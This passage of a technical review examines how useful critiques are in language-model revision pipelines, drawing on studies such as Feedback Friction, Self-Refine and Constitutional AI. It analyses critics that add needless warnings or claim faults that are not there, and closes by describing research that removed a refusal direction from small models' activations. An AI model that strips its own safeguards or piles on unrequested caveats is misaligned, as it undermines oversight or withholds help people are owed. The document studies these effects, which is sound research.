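How much of the 2.78-point gain comes from the critique's content depends on the comparison. The matched critique added 1.81 points (65% of the gain) over direct revision, 1.77 (64%) over the generic critique, which was the strongest of the three controls, and 2.23 (80%) over the shuffled critique. The last figure is higher because revisions made with shuffled critiques were worse than those made with no critique, presumably because the reviser tried to follow some of the irrelevant advice. The 65% figure is the relevant one for a builder deciding whether to keep the critic, since the alternative is revising with no critique.

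Even so, this is good evidence that a critique's content can matter. Neither the extra pass nor text that merely looks like a critique explains more than about a third of the gain. Untrained critics, which many pipelines use, appear to help less. The same reviser gained 1.49 points with critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model prompted in the ordinary way. It would have gained 0.97 points without a critique, so the critic accounts for only about a third of the improvement. Kim and colleagues give no intervals for these figures, so small differences, such as the 0.04 between direct revision and the generic critique, are not meaningful evidence.

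The shuffled condition also shows why a comparison of conditions has to measure quality as well as how far the critique moved the text. In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), a model refined abstracts repeatedly until further rounds changed very little, then did another round with or without outside feedback. On the study's measure of distance from the version without feedback, targeted feedback shifted the text by about 0.54, mismatched feedback by 0.43 and generic feedback by 0.26. Mismatched feedback moved the text about four-fifths as far as targeted feedback, but nearly all of the useful change came from targeted feedback.

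### Information that the reviser lacks

A critique is most likely to make a difference when it contains something the reviser could not have worked out. Yen and colleagues tested this on their benchmark of specialist reasoning, where each answer has to meet a list of requirements that the models do not see. For each task, they took the requirements that the first attempt had failed and counted how many the best later attempt met. Five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, each did 30 tasks, with up to five attempts per task.

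| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each attempt was independent | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a statement that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Researchers most often leave out the first row. In Yen and colleagues' tests, the critic without the rubric eliminated more than a third of the failures, but independent attempts did the same. A model that tries again several times will meet some of the missing requirements by luck, and the measure uses its best attempt. Without the results for independent attempts, Yen and colleagues might well have credited the critiques with the improvement.

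The effect of critiques written without the rubric varied by model. Three of the five models repaired fewer failures with these critiques than in independent attempts. Opus 4.7, for example, repaired 26.0% of its failures with them and 37.2% independently. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better with them than independently. When the critiques were written with the rubric, all five models repaired between 69.8% and 77.1% of their failures.

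The comparison has some flaws. Each condition began from its own first attempts, so the models had different failures to repair. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the critics with and without the rubric also differed in style, one giving instructions and the other asking questions. With only 30 tasks, the comparison could miss small effects, and the interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from −11.5 to +5.8 points. These flaws could not plausibly account for a doubling of the repair rate, but that doubling came from access to the rubric. The result therefore shows that these models can use a critique that contains new information, but not that a critic without privileged information can supply one.

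This is directly relevant to the constitutional loop, where the critic has little information that the reviser lacks. Bai and colleagues found that the critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores for their larger models.

In programming, a model can benefit from being told only that its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8% of the tasks in HumanEval Pro, one of the two programming benchmarks, when given five independent attempts. It solved 61.7% when the feedback after each failure stated only that the code had failed, and 97.5% when the feedback included details of the failed tests. Much of the benefit of detailed feedback thus came from learning that there was an error to look for. But the verdict alone raised the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points on either benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale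 with their planted errors. Feedback such as "Nope" raised the repair rate by 3.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and by 10.3 points for the smaller Qwen3-8B, roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation. So when a matched critique beats direct revision by only a few points, the critic may have contributed only the information that the answer was wrong.

### User feedback and the wrong judge

The full results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues cover two revisers, Gemini 3 Flash (large) and Qwen3-8B (small), and two sets of flawed answers. One set has 2,000 answers with planted errors, and the other has 1,000 answers that users complained about in real conversations. The judge received the feedback in every condition, including those where the reviser did not.

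| Flaws | Reviser | Resolved with feedback | Resolved without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 9.3 points |
| Planted | small | 80.8% | 49.2% | 31.6 points |
| Real | large | 89% | 70% | 19 points |
| Real | small | 53% | 26% | 27 points |

The second row comes from the paper's tables. The paper's text gives 77.9% and 42.7% for the same comparison, which would make the difference slightly larger. The rows for real complaints are also less certain, because the judge's verdicts on them agreed poorly with people's. Still, feedback helped in all four cases, and it helped the small reviser more.

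The usual way to compare two sets of revisions, asking a judge which revision of each answer is better, would have hidden most of this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran that comparison. For the large reviser on planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with it 27.2%, with ties for the rest. On real complaints, it preferred revisions made without feedback for both revisers, by 55.4% to 32.5% and by 51.8% to 35.0%. Revisions made with feedback won only for the small reviser on planted errors.

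Some of those preferences are reasonable, because when both revisions fix the error, the one made without feedback may also have improved other things. But the judge's preference for stylistic changes also contributes. When a model sorted the changes by type, revisions made with feedback had a larger share of changes to facts, completeness and logic, while those made without it had more changes to tone, concision and layout.

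Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took direct revisions that had failed to fix the error and revised them a second time, either with feedback or without it. The judge preferred the answers revised twice without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time.

A preference judge can therefore mistake a helpful critique for a harmful one, or the reverse, and the error is likely to be worst when the reviser is strong and the remaining flaws are subtle. Asking the judge about the flaw named in the critique avoids this problem, provided the question is the same for every condition. But this can be unfair to a direct revision, which may miss the named flaw and get no credit for fixing another that matters just as much. Planting errors largely avoids this bias because the researchers know what is wrong with each answer.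 For ordinary answers, it is safer to report both the improvement on the named flaw and the overall improvement.

### When any critique will do

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, used a control that falls between a generic critique and a shuffled one. Their questions describe situations in which a model that mistakes correlation for causation will give the wrong answer. They collected the questions that each model got wrong and tried three kinds of feedback. The first was the question "Are you sure?" The second was a critique of the model's causal reasoning, which might point out a common cause that the model had overlooked. The third was the control, which had the same length and framing as the causal critique but no causal vocabulary.

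| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo corrected (782 cases) | GPT-5.2 corrected (369 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| Control without causal vocabulary | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| Causal critique | 58.7% | 69.9% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the causal critique beat the control by 5.9 points, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). For GPT-5.2, the control beat the causal critique by 4.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.093). Chang and Geng conclude that causal content mattered for the older model and that any structured critique would work for the newer one.

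Even with GPT-4 Turbo, the critique's content accounted for surprisingly little of the improvement. The causal critique corrected 53.5 percentage points more of the errors than "Are you sure?" did. A control critique that didn't mention causes achieved 47.6 of those points, so only about 11% of the advantage depended on mentioning them. One possible explanation is that feedback that clearly signals an error will lead a model to abandon a wrong answer whatever else it contains. Content mattered much more in a separate test, where the critic did not know the right answer and the critique did not say that the model had made a mistake. In that test, causal critiques corrected 55.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, against 34.5% for critiques without the causal vocabulary.

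Testing only on wrong answers can't show whether telling a model it is incorrect also makes it abandon right ones. Chang and Geng found that it did so for between 10% and 31% of answers that had been right, while critiques without that statement caused no such reversals in about 300 tests. In a pipeline where most first answers are acceptable, a critique without that statement could easily be better, even though it corrects fewer errors.

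### What changes as revisers improve

Several of these results suggest that critiques matter less as revisers get stronger. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most planted errors by itself, so it had less to gain from feedback than Qwen3-8B did. When the only feedback was "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected half of its causal errors, while GPT-4 Turbo corrected one in twenty. That difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison involves only two models, each tested on its own mistakes.

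Among weak models, however, the relation is reversed. The small models of 2022 gained little or nothing from their own critiques. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) shows both patterns in one experiment on competition mathematics, with up to ten attempts at each problem. It compares a generic retry with the model's own feedback and with feedback from whichever model helped it most.

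| Reviser | Generic retry | Its own feedback | Best feedback from any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 24.6% | 20.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.4% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 61.7% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

Llama 8B could use good feedback but couldn't write it, and it scored lower with its own feedback than with a plain retry. Qwen3.5 9B nearly doubled its score with its own feedback. The two largest models gained much less from feedback, and other models' feedback helped them little more than their own. The best column slightly favours feedback because it reports the score with whichever critic turned out to help most. The highest scores cluster at a little over 70%, so the strongest models may have run out of problems that any of these critics could help with.

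If so, the critiques that lose value are those containing only what the reviser could find for itself. In Yen and colleagues' test, some of the strongest models available to them gained nothing from critics without the rubric, but repaired about three-quarters of their failures when the critic was given the requirements. A critic for a strong reviser therefore needs information the reviser doesn't have, such as test results, a reference document, a detailed rubric or a complaint from the person who asked. Critiques that come from rereading the same answer against the same principle are the most likely to become redundant.

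Stronger revisers also make uncontrolled comparisons more misleading. Kim and colleagues found that adherence and gain both rose when they gave the same critiques to larger revisers. Larger models may make better use of critiques, but this comparison had no direct-revision condition, and a larger model would probably have improved the answers more without the critiques as well. A builder who upgrades the reviser has to rerun the direct-revision condition, which takes one extra revision per test request, before concluding that the critic still helps.

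## Finding out whether the critic or the reviser is at fault

A revision can be bad because the critique was wrong or because the reviser failed to act on a correct one. These problems need different fixes. Improving the critic won't help if the reviser can't use correct critiques, and improving the reviser may only make it follow a mistaken critique more thoroughly.

### Reading the failures

The easiest method is to read failed revisions and decide what went wrong in each. Madaan and colleagues did this for *Self-Refine* in 2023. They read 35 runs that improved the answer and 35 that did not, drawn from two tasks, making code faster and solving mathematical word problems. In 33% of the failures the critic put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The reviser mishandled a good critique in only 6%, or about two cases.

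That puts 94% of the blame on the critic, partly because of the choice of tasks. One critique in the paper explains that a program is slow because it adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and gives the formula n(n+1)/2 as a replacement. A critique this specific leaves the reviser little to do except replace the loop with the formula.

The successful runs are informative too. The critique was accurate in 61% of them and partly wrong in another 33%, where the reviser fixed the answer anyway. Converting the percentages back into approximate numbers of runs gives this table:

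| Critique | Answer improved | Answer not improved |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 21 | 2 |
| Wrong or partly wrong | 12 | 33 |

The reviser succeeded far more often after accurate critiques (about 91% of the time) than after flawed ones (27%). Madaan and colleagues chose equal numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages are not success rates for the whole loop.

Counting cases in this way exaggerates the critic's share, since the reviser might have failed some of those 33 cases even with a good critique. Let p be the share of critiques that are right, s the reviser's success rate after a right critique, and w its success rate after a wrong one. Then

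failure rate = (1 − s) + (1 − p)(s − w).

The first term is the reviser's share, which would remain even if every critique were right. The second is the critic's share, which falls to zero when p reaches 1. With the numbers in the table, the terms are about 0.09 and 0.43, so the critic is responsible for about 83% of the failures.

Even this figure assumes that a good critique would have worked equally well on the answers that got bad ones, but those answers were probably harder to fix. To find out, researchers can give the reviser a correct critique of every answer and count the failures that remain. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, would have done badly on such a test. When Madaan and colleagues gave it correct feedback, it often repeated its answer or made up a conversation instead of revising.

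### Critics that know the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to make the critiques accurate by showing the critic the correct answer. The reviser, which they call a solver, first attempts a question. If it fails, the critic receives the question, every attempt so far, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. The critic has to point out the faulty steps, or explain how to proceed, without giving the answer away.

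A program then masks any answer left in the feedback. In multiple-choice questions it removes the correct letter, and in trivia questions it removes every accepted form of the answer. In multiplication problems it also removes the partial products, because the solver could otherwise just add them up. The solver then receives all its earlier attempts with the feedback on each and answers again, for up to ten attempts in total.

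The feedback was a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect, a critique by the solver itself, or a critique by a stronger model. Both kinds of critique drew on the correct answer. The solvers, all of them now old models, included Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and several Llama models.

Feedback cut Llama 3.3's errors on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 90 to 18. But accuracy consistently levelled off below what Jiang, Zhang and colleagues expected of a solver that made full use of the feedback. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, 14 problems remained unsolved by at least one of three Llama models, and five by all three.

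The 18 failures on GPQA are surprising because each question has only four options, so a solver that avoided the letters already marked wrong would be right by its fourth attempt. To fail ten times, a solver has to repeat a rejected letter at least seven times (or give an answer that the grading program can't read). Elimination also makes the successes harder to interpret, because a solver could reach the right letter without understanding the critique.

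To assign blame, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read the complete record of each problem that Claude 3.7 never solved. It chose among causes such as wrong feedback, a problem beyond the model's knowledge, and a solver that did not follow the feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. These are the results for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking:

| Questions | Solver did not use the feedback | Feedback was bad | Other |
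|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In *Self-Refine*, the reviser was at fault in 6% of failures, compared with at least 63% here. The two results are compatible because a critic that has the answer makes fewer mistakes, so the reviser is at fault in most of the failures that remain. The highest percentages may come from very few problems, though. The GPQA figures are exactly six-sevenths and one-seventh, as they would be with seven failures.

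The label also covers different kinds of failure. In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4, assuming that the region near the centre is a smaller rectangle. The correct answer is 1/2. The critique explained that the region's boundaries are generally slanted. When asked whether its understanding had changed, the model said yes and described the slanted boundaries correctly, but then answered 1/4 again. It is hard to tell whether the model resisted the critique or could not do the geometry. In either case, the fact that the model said it accepted the critique was not evidence that it would act on it.

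Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ruled out most of the causes they tested. Solvers were no more likely to fail to act on feedback about well-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia page visits, than about obscure ones. Six-digit multiplication improved more with feedback than five-digit multiplication, so difficulty alone did not explain the failures. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed to solve, only two were missed by all three, so the models did not share a fixed set of problem questions.

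Confidence was a better predictor of how much a model would improve, but only when measured by semantic entropy. This measure takes many sampled answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. The average probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict improvement. Models that kept giving the same answer were the most resistant to correction. A pipeline builder can roughly check for this by sampling a few first answers. This pattern doesn't prove that confidence causes the resistance, since a question that a model gets wrong in the same way every time may just be harder for it.

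The remedies were only partly successful. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, by 0.15 with each attempt produced more varied answers but hardly any additional correct ones. Results improved when the researchers also sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already proved wrong, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every dataset. The method also requires short answers that are easy to compare, so it would not work for a revised essay or a reply to a user.

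### Complete and correct feedback from a program

A critic that has the answer can still explain it badly, as the figures for bad feedback show. Jiang, Liu and colleagues, a separate group at Shenzhen University, avoided this problem in September 2026 by replacing the critic with a program. Their tasks have requirements that the program can check, and it lists every remaining violation after each draft. The same rules decide whether the draft succeeds, so the feedback cannot be wrong or incomplete.

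They used three families of requirements, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length.** The text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and keep three to five particular words or phrases. The feedback gives the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases.
- **Lexical.** Particular words must appear in the text, stand at given positions or end given sentences.
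- **Compositional.** The text must have a given number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a range of lengths.

Every case came from a text written by a person, so a solution always existed. Each of 19 models wrote its own first draft and then had up to eight revisions. A run counted as a success only if a single draft met every requirement. The table gives the final success rates of nine of the models, in per cent:

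| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
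| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Since every model received the same kind of feedback and the feedback was always right, the spread from 17.4% to 99.8% must come from the models. Size does not explain it, since Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on average than Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Which model uses feedback better also depends on what the feedback is about. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 points on exact length but lost to it by more than 22 points on lexical requirements. A builder should therefore test a reviser on the kind of critique its pipeline will give it.

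The near-perfect scores at the top took several rounds. This is the share of exact-length cases solved after each number of revisions, in per cent:

| Model | First draft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
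| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |

A single revision fixed only 29% of the failing drafts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 38% of those by Claude Opus 5. Many pipelines revise only once, and there even these models would have failed most of the time after a perfect critique. On lexical requirements, the first revision fixed 69% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but only 25% of Claude Opus 5's.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues did not run a condition without feedback, so some of the improvement could be due to luck over repeated attempts. For the strongest models, luck can't account for much of it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, it would have succeeded in at most about 38% of the cases.

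A good score might also reflect a good first draft that needed little repair. To rule this out, Jiang, Liu and colleagues exchanged drafts between four small models on 240 exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76.2% of its own drafts. The table compares it with the other three, again in per cent:

| Other model | Llama revises the other model's drafts | Other model revises its own drafts | Other model revises Llama's drafts |
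|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4 | 8.3 | 12.9 |

The results depended very strongly on the reviser and only slightly on the source of the draft. Exchanging drafts between models is an easy test to run in any pipeline that already uses more than one.

Some of the low scores may understate what the models can do. The smaller models ran with any thinking mode switched off, which affects most of the Qwen3 models. The wording of the feedback also mattered, even though its content was always correct. On 60 of the cases, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 83.3% of the time with the standard wording, 76.7% with a concise one and 65.0% with a structured one. Success meant only meeting the listed requirements, so a draft that reached its word count by padding would have passed.

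### How much of the requested change the reviser makes

An advantage of word counts is that the requested change and the actual change are both numbers. If a draft has 180 words and the target is 200, the requested change is +20. If the revision has 190 words, the actual change is +10, so the reviser has under-corrected.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a reviser always makes half the requested change and rounds down to a whole word.

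| Revision | Words before | Requested change | Actual change | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | +20 | +10 | 190 |
| 2 | 190 | +10 | +5 | 195 |
| 3 | 195 | +5 | +2 | 197 |
| 4 | 197 | +3 | +1 | 198 |
| 5 | 198 | +2 | +1 | 199 |
| 6 | 199 | +1 | 0 | 199 |

The last three revisions all leave the text at 199 words, so the reviser still misses the target after eight rounds. But each of the first five revisions moved the text in the right direction, and a judge would have marked each one as partly carrying out the request. Without the rounding, a reviser that makes a fraction k of every requested change leaves (1 − k)ᵗ of the original error after t revisions. The error shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the reviser overshoots and approaches the target from alternate sides. If k is above 2, each revision makes the error larger.

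Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured how ten small models respond to feedback about length. They kept each draft fixed and changed only the target, so that the feedback asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. A model's response curve shows its median actual change at each requested change, and a perfect reviser's actual change would always equal the requested one. They drew the curves from 24 texts and checked them on 48 others, where the curves looked much the same.

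Few of the models behaved like the reviser in the example. Qwen3 32B cut too many words when asked to shorten the text and added too few when asked to lengthen it. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a median change of zero for every request from ten words fewer to twenty words more. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in 49.8% of its revisions and changed it in the right direction in only 47.4%, compared with 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

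The difference between those last two models comes partly from their later training. Before instruction training, both often failed to shorten a text when asked. The training raised Llama's share of changes in the right direction from 30.7% to 90.1%. For Qwen, it mainly reduced the share of revisions that increased the error, from 47.3% to 14.2%, and raised the share that left the count unchanged, from 35.9% to 49.8%.

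These curves are more useful for describing a reviser than for predicting its success. Gemma 2 9B had a curve close to the ideal, yet it solved only 29.6% of the exact-length cases. A median can be right even when most revisions miss by a word or two, and missing by one word still counts as a failure. In real runs of several rounds, a model's own curve predicted its edits with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a shared curve. But for six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change at all was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The study doesn't report curves for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear whether they reach the target by small corrections or by rewriting the text until the count is right.

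### Repeated drafts and earlier dialogue

In most failed runs, the model at some point produced a draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one. This happened in 84.8% of the failed runs on exact length, 78.7% on lexical requirements and 90.2% on compositional ones. In each family, about half or more of the failures ended with the same draft three times in a row. Yen and colleagues found the same behaviour in programming tasks, where models resubmitted their work unchanged.

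During the first four revisions on exact length, the Qwen3 models returned an earlier draft between 44% and 71% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and under 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A low repetition rate does not guarantee success, since Granite 3.3 8B returned an earlier draft only 6.8% of the time but solved just 12.3% of the cases.

A run that has begun to repeat itself rarely recovers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied runs still unsolved after four revisions. They estimated that if every draft so far was a repeat, the odds of success in the next four revisions were about 5% of the odds with no repeats (95% interval 2% to 13%), after adjusting for how far each draft was from its target. This is a correlation, and repetition may only be a symptom of a case the model can't solve. More rounds seldom helped either. When the researchers let 144 failed runs continue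 up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

Keeping earlier answers and critiques in the prompt might lead the model to repeat itself, by giving it several copies of the same draft to imitate. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues kept the full history so that the model could learn from its mistakes and avoid repeating them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the history causes repetition, using runs in which the model had just repeated a draft. They continued each run twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback.

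Removing the dialogue reduced repetition but seldom led to success. On exact length, the share of runs whose next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, and edits were more likely to go in the right direction. Final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM, and Llama's gain was not statistically significant in one of the two tests (p = 0.064).

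On other tasks, removing the dialogue sometimes made repetition worse. One reason is that if the first revision is identical to the first draft, deleting the dialogue recreates the prompt that led to the repeat, and a model that always picks the most likely next word will repeat it again. Across nine combinations of model and task, removing the dialogue changed how often the model produced a new draft by between −61 and +36 points. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

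A pipeline should check for identical drafts, which takes almost no compute, and stop running further rounds when it finds them. Clearing the dialogue is worth one try. If that fails, switching to a different reviser is probably the better option, because the choice of reviser mattered a lot when the models exchanged drafts.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Feedback Friction* reports that models resist even nearly perfect feedback, while the exact-feedback study found two models that almost always succeed with it. Progress may explain part of the difference, since Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 from 2026, but no model took part in both studies. Progress can't explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B is older than Claude 3.7 and solved 97.3% of the compositional cases.

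The feedback also left different amounts of work to the reviser. "Delete twelve words" almost describes the finished edit. A critique in *Feedback Friction* might explain why one step of a proof fails, but with the answer masked, the solver still had to find the correct step and everything that follows from it. A reviser can understand such a critique perfectly and still fail because the problem is too hard. Models may also be less likely to resist feedback about word count. A model that is confident in a wrong physics answer has some reason to doubt a critic, but it has no similar reason to keep its text at 188 words.

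Yen and colleagues' comparison of critics with and without the rubric helps to separate these explanations because it tested recent models on a demanding task. The repair rate was 73.8% with the rubric and 36.8% without it. By the same reasoning as in the formula above, about 37 of the 63 points lost without the rubric were due to the critic and 26 to the reviser. The split is approximate because even a critic with the rubric can write a poor critique. But it suggests that strong revisers in 2026 still fail to use a fair amount of correct advice when the work is difficult, and that the near-perfect scores on word counts and sentence lengths are partly due to the requests being simple.

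### Running the test on written principles

No program can list every way an answer violates a principle such as "avoid being condescending", so a builder has to get correct critiques another way. One option is to plant the violation, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with factual errors. Another is to collect perhaps fifty failed revisions and have a person write a full and correct critique of each original answer. These critiques should be about as detailed as the critic's own, because if the person dictates the replacement sentences, the reviser only has to copy them and the test will be too easy.

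The reviser should then revise each answer several times from the handwritten critique and several times from the original one. Retrying the original critiques is necessary because the builder chose cases that had failed, and some would succeed on a second try by chance. Suppose the new revisions succeed 20% of the time with the original critiques and 70% of the time with the handwritten ones (invented figures). Then about 20% of the failures were bad luck, 50% were the critic's fault, and the remaining 30% would remain even with an excellent critic.

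For that last group, the builder can run the independent retry with the principle added to the prompt. If the reviser never produces an acceptable answer, it can't do the task, and better critiques won't help. If it often does, discarding such drafts would work better than revising them.

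## Self-critiques that change nothing

A model usually has no new information when it criticises its own answer. The critique may still help, since a fault can be easier to spot than to avoid. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, argue that models trained to follow instructions are better at noticing when an answer breaks a principle than at writing one that keeps to it. But a self-critique can be idle, meaning the revision would have been much the same without it. There are signs of idle critiques in the constitutional loop and in the long reasoning that many models write before they answer, where they often check their own work.

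### Critiqued and direct revisions in *Constitutional AI*

Bai and colleagues wrote each of their sixteen principles as a critique request and a revision request. The critic works from the first and the reviser from the second, so the principle can shape the revision even if the critique is worthless.

To find out whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues also had models revise answers without critiquing them first. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained on people's choices to predict which answers they would find less harmful. For small models, the critiqued revisions generally scored higher. For large models, the scores were nearly equal, though the critiqued revisions were always slightly ahead. The paper's introduction lists the benefit of critiques among the main results without mentioning that it almost disappears in large models.

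Bai and colleagues also read critiques by their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. Some were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, which suggests that the reviser relied largely on the request, the answer and its own instructions.

The number of principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness score either. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions, which would help in the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure the variety. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 and still got strong results on safety tests. Neither finding shows that principles have no effect. Many of Bai and colleagues' sixteen principles are nearly equivalent, and a single harmlessness score doesn't capture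 changes in tone or in the kind of help offered.

The near-tie between critiqued and direct revisions also has limits as evidence. Bai and colleagues warn that preference model scores become less trustworthy at the high end, where good revisions by large models would fall, so the scores may hide a real difference. The requests were also attempts to draw out harmful answers, many of them blatant, and a critique can add little when the fault is obvious. Most importantly, two sets of revisions can have the same average score and differ greatly in content. The experiment shows that critiques brought large models little or no extra gain in harmlessness, but it did not measure how much the revisions depended on the critiques.

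### Four critiques of one answer

The paper's appendix includes a full example. Someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model recommends busy hours and small items such as candy and gum. Four rounds of critique and revision follow.

| Round | What the critique says | What changes in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer helps someone commit a crime, and stealing cheap items can hurt poorer communities and store employees. | The advice goes. The answer now calls theft unethical and against the law, and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. |
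| 2 | The answer is perfect. | "Against the law" becomes "illegal", and a phrase about the cost of groceries appears at the end. |
| 3 | The answer should say that theft is illegal and harms society, and should discourage it more strongly. | The answer adds that theft harms others and oneself, and ends with a plea not to commit a crime. |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. The answer should only say that stealing is wrong and point to sources of help. | The legal language goes, along with the direct advice against theft. A line about treating others ethically appears. |

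Nearly all of the improvement comes in the first round, and the critique could have caused only part of it. The model removed the advice on stealing, as the critique implied it should, but any plausible revision request would have led to the same change. The most useful addition, food banks, does not appear in the critique.

In the second round, the critic finds nothing wrong, but the reviser changes the text anyway. This is almost inevitable because all sixteen of the pipeline's revision requests are for a new version, and only one includes "if possible". The changes here are harmless, but a reviser that has to rewrite a good answer may damage it.

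The last two critiques do seem to have had an effect, though not a very useful one. The third was that the answer should state that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth was written as if the readers were young, although nothing in the conversation suggests a child. It presumably came from the principle about content unsuitable for children. The revision request for that principle is to make the answer more age-appropriate, which might have produced the same result without the critique. The resulting revision removed the legal language recommended in the third critique.

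Some of the overstatement comes from the prompts. Four of the sixteen critique requests call for the strongest argument that the answer was harmful or could be better. A critic that follows such a request will name a fault whether or not there is one.

### What an idle critique can still explain

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly for transparency, and also because they might help uncover subtler harms. The example gives some reason to doubt the transparency argument. Someone auditing the first round would find a concern about poorer communities in the critique, but nothing in the revision reflects it.

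A critique that had no influence on the revision might still accurately describe what was wrong with the first answer. That would be useful to an auditor, but many of these critiques were inaccurate. They do still show how the critic interprets a principle. Someone writing a constitution could learn from the fourth critique that the critic applies the principle about children to conversations between adults, which is a good reason to reword that principle. This use doesn't require any revision, so a builder could get the same benefit by running the critic on a sample of answers and leaving it out of the production pipeline.

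### Missed harms and added warnings

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined where self-critique and revision fail in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, by removing one direction from their internal activations, to isolate the effect of critique and revision. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, 15 in each of six categories, then criticised its answers and rewrote them. Revision made the answers of the two Llama-based models much less harmful. One of these, a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less.

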